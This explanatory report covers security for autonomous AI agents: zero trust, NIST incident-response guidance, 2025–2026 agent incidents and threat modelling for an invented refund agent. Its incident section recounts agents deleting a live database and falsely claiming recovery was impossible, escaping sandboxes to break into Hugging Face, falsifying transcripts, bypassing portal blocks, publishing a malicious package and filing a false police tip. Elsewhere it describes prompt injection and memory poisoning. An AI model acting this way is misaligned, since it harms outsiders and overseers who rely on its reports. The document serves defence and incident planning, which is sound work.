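# Autonomous AI agents: threat models, zero trust and recovery from incidents

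## Background: agents, zero trust and incident response

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little human intervention. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. A chatbot running on an LLM writes answers and leaves any action to a person, while an agent can itself change a database, send an email or pay a supplier, using access rights that its operator gave it. Operators who want to limit the damage an agent can do mostly draw on zero trust and incident response, two established parts of computer security. Zero trust deals with which requests a system should allow, and incident response with what an organisation does once something has gone wrong. Both were developed to deal with human users, ordinary software and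 outside attackers, and much of the difficulty with agents comes from how they differ from all three.

### How an agent works

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe the parts of an agent in joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced on 1 May. They list the LLM itself, tools, outside sources of data, memory and a way of planning. One of their sample goals is "minimise downtime for this server". An agent with that goal would work in a cycle:

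1. **Read.** The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a text for the model: the goal, the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. **Decide.** The model replies with more text. Either it declares the task finished or it asks for a tool call, meaning one request to an outside program or service. Here it might ask for the server's error log.
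3. **Call the tool.** The harness runs the request.
4. **Read the result.** The harness adds the log to the text and sends the whole of it back to the model, which decides again.

The cycle may run a few times or hundreds of times. The model only produces text and never accesses the server itself. The harness turns some of that text into actions, so an operator can record or block tool calls in the harness.

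To run the request, the harness needs credentials, which work like digital keys. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells operators to list the kinds of credentials an AI system may hold: roles it runs under, keys to programming interfaces, accounts that belong to a program instead of a person, and tokens that let one party act for another. A server generally treats a command with valid credentials the same way regardless of which person or program decided to send it.

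An LLM by itself retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory during a task is the text that the harness resends with each call. Many agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes or records that they keep and reread in later sessions, so a wrong note can affect later work. Some agents can also start sub-agents, which each take on a piece of the task and run their own cycle. A sub-agent's goal comes from another model's output, and a person may never have read it. The six agencies warn that trust extends from one agent to the next, so an attacker who gains control of one agent can affect every agent that relies on its output.

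### Why nobody can list an agent's actions in advance

An engineer can in principle read a conventional program's code and work out what it will do with a given input. Nobody can do this for an agent, partly because a short goal leaves out nearly everything the operator cares about. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. The agent has met the goal as written but left the system open to attack. Researchers call this specification gaming. A longer instruction helps, but the operator would have to think of each bad shortcut beforehand.

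Outsiders can also supply an agent's inputs. An agent that handles email reads whatever strangers send, and the harness places those messages in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and replies from outside tools can also contain such text.

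Two runs of an agent may differ even when the goal and inputs are the same. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it commonly picks among the likely ones at random. Small differences add up over a long task. If an agent takes its most likely action 95% of the time at each step, it follows the most likely path over 20 steps in only about 36% of runs (0.95 to the power of 20). The other 64% depart from that path at some point, mostly without harm, but each departure changes what the agent reads next. A successful test is therefore evidence of how likely the agent is to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the next run will go well. The six agencies add that LLM-based agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them, which further weakens the evidence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security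 Gaps*, varying outputs also make incidents difficult for investigators to reproduce.

An operator can still list an agent's tools and credentials, and the resources each credential opens. As long as the agent's access stays restricted to that list, the operator knows the limits of what it can do, though not what it will choose to do. The six agencies base their advice on this. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some operators have evidently already gone well beyond that advice.

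### Zero trust

Company networks used to rely on a firewall to separate the inside from the outside, and a machine on the inside could reach many others with few further checks. This made sense while the staff and the computers were in the same buildings. Now, according to *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a company's resources are spread over its own sites and several clouds, and employees and partners connect from anywhere on any device. A single boundary no longer encloses everything, and an intruder who gets past a boundary once may be able to move around freely. Zero trust is a security architecture that does not grant access based on network location and checks requests against policy. The practice guide builds on the concepts and principles in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues,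 2020), which specialists often call by its NIST number, SP 800-207.

In a zero trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. In an example from CyberDefenders' *What Is Zero Trust Architecture?*, a user on a laptop tries to open an internal application, and the enforcement point in front of the application asks the decision point for permission. According to the software firm Tetrate, the decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which works with the enforcement point to carry it out. In NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft of the practice guide, the criteria include the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user's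 behaviour is consistent. If the request meets the policy, the system opens a secure session and keeps assessing the risk until the session ends. SecurityWeek notes that the model does not distinguish between a person and a process, so an agent can be a principal, meaning a person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to.

### Incident response

An agent can do harm with requests that pass all these checks. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an account may have permission to use a tool in ways that the task does not authorise. For example, an operator might want a purchasing agent to compare offers but never place an order. If the agent's supplier account allows both, a policy that checks only the account's permissions will allow an order. Better policies can prevent some of these cases, but an operator also needs a plan for the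 rest.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out NIST's current guidance on such plans, better known as SP 800-61r3. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces its ancestry to 1991. The 2012 edition showed incident response as a circle that a separate team went round once per incident, and the lessons came at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they make incident response part of the everyday management of risk. In plain words, their model comes to five activities:

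- **Prepare.** The organisation learns what systems and risks it has, puts safeguards in place and writes down who may do what in an emergency, including who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system.
- **Detect.** Staff find possible attacks and compromises and analyse them. A failed login is an event; it takes analysis to tell whether an incident lies behind it.
- **Respond.** The team contains the incident, removes its cause and tells those who need to know.
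- **Recover.** The team restores the affected systems and normal operations.
- **Learn.** People pass on lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for the recovery to finish, and the organisation changes its safeguards and procedures accordingly.

Planners set two recovery targets before anything fails. The recovery time objective is the longest interruption of a service that the organisation will accept. The recovery point objective is the largest loss of data it will accept, measured as time before the failure. For example, a shop copies its order database every night at 02:00. On Tuesday at 14:00 the disk fails, and by 17:00 the technicians have the 02:00 copy running. The shop was without its database for three hours and has lost twelve hours of orders. If its recovery time objective was four hours and its recovery point objective was one hour, it met the first and missed the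 second by eleven hours. Only more frequent copies would have reduced the loss of orders, because a faster repair would still have restored the 02:00 copy.

A disk failure is obvious right away, but a stream of wrong entries may not be. Suppose a faulty program, or an agent, began writing false orders into the same database at 09:00 on Monday and nobody noticed until 14:00 on Tuesday. The copy made early on Tuesday already contains false orders. The last clean copy dates from 02:00 on Monday, and restoring it would also erase 36 hours of genuine orders, unless someone can separate them from the false ones. Hourly copies would only cut that loss to about 29 hours, the time the false orders went unnoticed. For this kind of damage, detecting the problem quickly matters more than making copies often.

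Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US law. It covers an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. All seven of their examples involve an attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong records using access rights its operator gave it fits the first half of the definition poorly. It fits the second half if the deletion breaks one of the operator's policies, so operators have a good reason to write a policy that covers such deletions.

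In *AI Incident Management*, slides from a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose dividing AI incidents into two types. An AI cybersecurity incident is an attack on the AI system, such as prompt injection or model theft. An AI-induced incident is harm caused by the use or malfunction of the AI, whether or not anyone breached its security. Agents can produce both types, sometimes within the same hour.

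### The Key Practices of 2026 and the planned revision of SP 800-61

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to incorporate AI into existing incident-response standards and practice. One result was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 16 October 2026. US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, whether or not a system outperforms people. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, traces this usage to Executive Order 14434.

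The Key Practices deal mainly with agents that break their operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker. According to the National Law Review, the ten practices fall into five stages, with two each for preparing, detecting and responding, one for recovering and three for reporting. The stages follow SP 800-61r3 closely, except that reporting is a separate stage and learning is not. The agencies put the after-action report under recovery and the sharing of lessons under reporting. According to the ixbt.com article, the document contains no fundamentally new methods of protection and is a common checklist of existing ones. That description seems fair, and it is mostly good news for operators because their existing tools and skills still apply.

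The practices have a narrow intended audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as aiming them at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased agents running "with reduced safeguards". The agencies add that the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. A company that buys an agent to answer its customers will have to work out which parts apply to it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that the outside organisations harmed by agents under test in 2026 fall outside the stated audience, because they were not training or evaluating anything. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in the point, but his reading of the audience agrees with CISA's description.

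The practices are voluntary, and the agencies expressly decline to offer them as legal or compliance guidance. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. This is plausible, given how few other official texts exist. The lawyers also call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents, but they overlook the guidance that six agencies, including CISA and the NSA, published in May. That earlier guidance is more directly useful to an ordinary business because it is meant for organisations that deploy and operate agents as well as for developers.

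NIST plans a broader update of SP 800-61, MeriTalk reports, and is considering two parts that match the split in Raunak and Cihon's slides. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the workshop of 14 May 2026 at which the two presented, which had more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. The report describes the work as urgent because response life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than human responders can react. They also doubted that isolating one machine, the usual first step, would be enough, because an agent can go on acting through every other service it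 has access to. NIST has set no deadlines for the revision, so for now operators have to adapt SP 800-61r3 to agents without an official text that covers the harm a deployed agent does on its own.

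## What went wrong in agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Operators have a growing number of real failures to learn from. Agents have deleted a live database, pushed a stranger off a waiting list, broken into other organisations and sent the police a false tip. The fullest accounts mostly come from the companies whose agents caused the incidents, and outsiders have checked only parts of those accounts.

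### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software for users. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had told the agent not to touch anything, according to Vanlightly in *Remediation*. The agent still had access to the production database, the live one that users depend on, and deleted the data there. The database held thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware. When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had run database commands without permission.

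The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved version, because the agent had destroyed every version. This was false. In a post of 19 July, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and adds that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that he could still restore. The agent had described the deletion broadly correctly, but that was no guide to whether its answer about recovery was accurate.

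Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because it protects the live data whatever the agent does.

Vanlightly came across a second case a few days later. A user asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move command then destroyed a file. The agent listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. The user has since deleted his post, so the evidence is now second-hand. Vanlightly concludes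 that an agent that has lost track of the real state of a system may do more damage by trying to repair it. The Replit case supports this conclusion, since a person had to disregard the agent to get the data back.

### The gym waiting list, August 2026

A gym customer asked an AI assistant to book classes. According to an Australian Signals Directorate (2026) alert of 11 August, which relies on an ABC News report, the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

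The alert omits the date of the booking and how the user found out. It also omits the assistant's access rights, so it is unclear whether the booking system permitted the removal or the agent exploited a flaw in it. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had no dealings with the agent. The gym's staff could perhaps have restored the customer's place, but only if somebody told them before the class filled up.

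### The Drift token theft, August 2025

An attacker can also use an agent's access without involving the agent. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent, talked to visitors on companies' websites. It held tokens that gave it access to those companies' customer records in Salesforce, a sales database. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen such tokens. From 8 August, the attackers used them to copy records from many companies, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other services.

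Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. This ended the access, but nobody could get the copied records back, and the affected companies had to replace any passwords stored in them. The tokens alone gave the attackers access, so they did not need to trick the AI model.

### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research took part in METR's inquiry.

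The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, the flag, as proof of success. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could reach an internal server to install software packages. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do.

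Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed. Stuck agents got past their isolation, used the package server as a message board and then broke into Hugging Face. METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

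The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the correct flag but assumed, after reading about the test online, that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so those agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

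Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's security team cut off network access on 13 July, after the intruder had taken about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system without naming its owner. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine their own agents, and the next day the staff found credentials that matched those taken from Hugging Face.

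OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the package server, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made several repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the report as showing that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

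Much of the damage to the computers was repairable. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It reported that all agents running on that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The loss of secrecy was permanent because agents had copied private data, some of it into a public dataset, and deleting those copies does not remove any that others had already made.

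METR's report acknowledges the limits of its inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They did not examine OpenAI's response or check its technical report. The inquiry therefore provides independent support for the numbers of agents and messages, but the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. That account is more credible because it reflects poorly on the company.

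### The Medicare portal, June 2026

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found an earlier case. On 18 June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. It was using the public pages of the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without an account. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got past the restrictions and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI as saying that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence the agent had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

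Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the access, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August but did not inform the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and Guardian reporting, says that the notice was emailed to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

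Nobody knew about the agent's access to the files for roughly two months, then OpenAI alone knew for nearly four weeks, and the agency took another twelve days to ask its first questions. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government could not undo the access and could only protect the files better from then on. The responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform. OpenAI found the activity in a review of training and evaluation records, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that it was not clear whether the agent was under test at the time.

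### Anthropic's test agents and the package on 15 systems

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July also prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). In three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins either.

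The task was again to break into a target and retrieve something hidden there. Anthropic explains that its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The agents had access anyway because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the environment, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One agent, running on the model Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers install code from. TechRadar lists a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed it. Removing such a package from the library prevents further installations, but each of the 15 owners still has to find out what it did on their machine.

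Anthropic first attributed the incidents to human error and, according to The Decoder, believed that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented all three. One of the models did stop when it recognised that it had reached a system unrelated to the exercise. But this explanation became harder to accept in September, when Anthropic published a wider review of 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes "recklessness", a tendency to keep working at a task even when doing so could cause harm. The Mythos 5 agent repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning despite clear evidence to the contrary, and better instructions help only if an agent also takes such evidence into account.

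### The false police tip, July 2026

Anthropic also had an agent running on its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of those pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the witness form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The agent needed no special access because anyone can send in a tip.

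Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic was lucky that the police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators and there was nothing to correct. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have had a false lead for more than two months before anyone warned them.

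### Five ways of failing

These cases are better evidence of what can go wrong with an agent than of how often it will. The Hugging Face agents ran with reduced safeguards on a hacking task, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs come to about one in 47,000, but those runs were tests, and the figure includes only incidents the review found. Ordinary businesses may well have failures they never publish. Five problems stand out in the cases we do have.

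The first is an action that was permitted but unwanted. Replit's agent had the access it needed to delete the data, and the police form accepted tips from anyone. This is an old fault, because a tired administrator or a badly written script with the same access can also wipe a database. But nobody can check an agent's steps beforehand as they could a script's, and instructions are a weak substitute. Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's instructions, which covered everything, and Anthropic's list of prohibitions had a gap.

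Conventional software can report success when it has failed, but agents can also write a persuasive, wrong explanation of why recovery is impossible. The Hugging Face agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they assumed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator therefore needs records that the agent cannot write to.

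Spread between agents is the newest of the five. Computer worms have long copied themselves from machine to machine, but these agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and another that then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this. The evidence all comes from one incident with an unusually large number of agents, so a business that runs a single agent has less reason to worry about this kind of spread.

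Agents also harmed outsiders: a gym customer, Hugging Face, an Australian agency and the owners of 15 systems. Worms and spam harmed outsiders long before agents existed, but now an agent with an innocent task, such as looking up health spending, may end up breaking into someone else's computer. That computer's owner never agreed to the agent's use and cannot read its transcripts, so they depend on the operator for an explanation.

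Human intruders have often stayed hidden for months, but late discovery is a worse problem with agents because they work faster and can do far more in that time. The developers already had evidence of the Medicare access and Anthropic's three break-ins in their own records, but they looked for it only after the Hugging Face breach. More alerts would not necessarily have helped with that breach. An alert went off on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the people who investigated it let the test continue.

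## Writing a threat model for a system with an agent in it

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it and how much damage it would do. A conventional one lists assets, actors, entry points and trust boundaries. Assets are things worth protecting, such as money and data. Actors are the people and programs that could cause harm, including careless ones. An entry point is any place where outsiders can put something into the system. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, so it is a natural place for a check.

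In this example, an invented online retailer with 40,000 customers has a refund agent that answers support tickets around the clock. The agent can read tickets, read and change customer records, issue refunds of up to $200 each, send email and write notes to its persistent memory. In a normal hour it issues 30 refunds averaging $40, or $1,200 in all.

When clerks did this work, the threat model was short. The assets were the retailer's money and its customers' data, and the actors were dishonest customers, outside thieves and dishonest clerks. Outsiders could get in through the ticket form or the staff login page. The main trust boundary was between the ticket form and the customer database. Software stored and displayed each ticket, but only a clerk acted on its contents.

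### What an agent adds

With the agent in place, every text it reads is an entry point, including the tickets, the delivery notes that customers typed into their own records, the replies from the retailer's other services and the agent's own earlier notes. A delivery note from three years ago could contain an instruction that did nothing until the agent read it. Saul advises operators to map an AI system's data flows from end to end, including feedback loops. The refund agent's memory would appear twice on such a map, as a place the agent writes to and as a source it reads.

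The agent also belongs on the list of actors. Nelson lists AI as the victim or target of an incident and as a deceiver working for an attacker or a defender. An agent can also be the source of the harm. Suppose the refund agent pays out thousands of dollars that nobody was owed. A thief may have stolen its credentials, a customer may have hidden an instruction in a ticket, or the agent may have misread the returns policy, and the payments could look identical in each case.

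An agent that follows the hidden instruction is a confused deputy, a program induced to use its privileges for someone who has fewer. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the system's billing records. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not detect that it was using its own permission for someone else's request.

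A compiler accepts only a few kinds of input, so its owner could fix the fault by checking file names, but no complete list of dangerous inputs exists for an agent, because it accepts requests in any wording. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies add that the resulting log entries look legitimate, because the trusted agent did carry out the actions.

### The five risk categories

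In their guidance of May 2026, the six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

**Privilege.** An agent can do as much damage as its access allows, and organisations often grant too much access for convenience. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Attackers can also pose as an agent by stealing its keys, which is easier if the keys never change or several agents share them.

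**Design and configuration.** Some systems check permissions only when the agent starts, then rely on that result. An attacker who arrives later can use the outdated approval. The agencies describe a support agent with this flaw and an insecure third-party scheduling component. The attacker takes over the component, uses the support agent to reach account functions, and then moves to the billing and refund agents, which are not properly separated from it.

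**Behaviour.** An agent may find a harmful shortcut to its goal, misunderstand an ambiguous request, give false information or combine tools in an unforeseen way. For example, the refund agent might discover that the quickest way to close a ticket is to pay whatever the customer asks. An attacker can also manipulate an agent into any of these behaviours.

**Structure.** Connections between agents and tools can turn a small fault into a large one. In the agencies' scenario, a planning error makes several agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and attackers exploit this by publishing malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones.

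**Accountability.** When several agents contribute to a decision, their logs may be scattered, very long and repetitive. After a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused it. Poor accountability does no direct damage, but it makes the damage from other threats last longer.

The categories overlap. The agencies' main example under behaviour is an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs although the insider has no right to delete them. The agent is acting as a confused deputy, a problem the agencies discuss under privilege. A threat modeller should use the categories to look for missing risks and not spend long deciding where each risk belongs.

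### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

The agencies recommend threat modelling with up-to-date lists of known risks, and they name the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is more specific than the five categories and works well as a checklist. Applied to the refund agent, it gives:

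1. **Agent goal hijack.** Text in a ticket replaces the agent's goal with the sender's.
2. **Tool misuse and exploitation.** The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for instance by splitting a $1,000 refund into five of $200.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse.** A customer gets the agent to change a record that the customer could not change.
4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities.** An outside component, such as an address checker, turns out to be malicious.
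5. **Unexpected code execution.** The agent has no tool that runs code, so this risk is low until someone adds one.
6. **Memory and context poisoning.** A false note influences how the agent handles later tickets.
7. **Insecure inter-agent communication.** This doesn't apply while the agent works alone.
8. **Cascading failures.** Wrong entries in customer records spread to the warehouse and the accounts.
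9. **Human-agent trust exploitation.** A supervisor approves a bad refund because the agent's explanation is convincing.
10. **Rogue agents.** The agent departs from its intended function, with or without an attacker's influence.

Poisoned memory and misplaced human trust are easy to overlook in the agencies' five categories, but OWASP gives each its own entry. Recording why an item doesn't apply is also useful, because the reason may stop being true.

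MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS lists the techniques that attackers use against AI, groups them by their purpose in an attack and illustrates them with case studies. Its entries include poisoning an agent's memory and sending data out through an agent's tools. A threat modeller can link these techniques into a plausible attack on the refund agent and ask which safeguard would interrupt it. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so it is of little help with an agent that causes harm when no attacker is involved.

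### Control incidents and the dispute over "instructed" actions

US agencies now have a term for that kind of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to set the scope of the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. An "SI control near-miss", according to the National Law Review, is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders, both of which the refund agent could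 make.

Under the agencies' definition, an incident does not require harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access and reduced safeguards. The agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, and Eurasia Review treats the episode as a near miss. It looks more like an incident under the agencies' definition, because the agents had already gone beyond their task.

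The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in a ticket, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. They do the same if somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into the model, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The distinction matters because the two causes need different fixes. After an injection, the retailer has to find the planted text, remove every copy and close the route it came by. If the agent misread the returns policy by itself, the retailer has to correct the instructions, reduce the agent's access or change the model. Developers also need separate figures to learn how often their models overstep when no attacker is involved.

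Critics reply that nobody knows the cause when an incident begins. An expert at the identity security company BeyondTrust argued this in a sponsored article on BleepingComputer, which the news site Lebanon24 summarised in Arabic. At the outset, an investigator has an identity, its permissions and a log of its actions, but usually doesn't know the agent's intent. The expert would therefore first ask whose credentials were in use. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that could become victims. Both firms sell security services, but independent evidence supports the point that the cause is hard to find. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection altogether.

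Public accounts of past incidents are of limited use. The security company Manifold collected 59 reported cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The companies may know more than they published, so this figure does not measure how often investigators find the cause.

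The critics are right about the first hours of an incident, but the definition becomes useful later. If the retailer finds that its agent has issued 120 refunds of $200 in the past hour, it should stop the payments and withdraw the agent's credentials whatever the cause. It doesn't need to know whether to look for an attacker until it has done both. A response plan should therefore start from the effects and let staff record the cause as unknown until they have evidence. NIST's guidance already covers attacks, so the cases that the definition excludes still have a procedure, but a team that guesses the cause too early may follow the wrong procedure.

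Some cases may be hard to classify even after a full investigation. During the Hugging Face breach, one agent posted a message telling another agent, which had paused, to go ahead. An agent that acts on such a message is following neither its operator nor an attacker in the usual sense, and it is debatable whether another agent counts as an adversarial source.

### The refund agent's reachable actions

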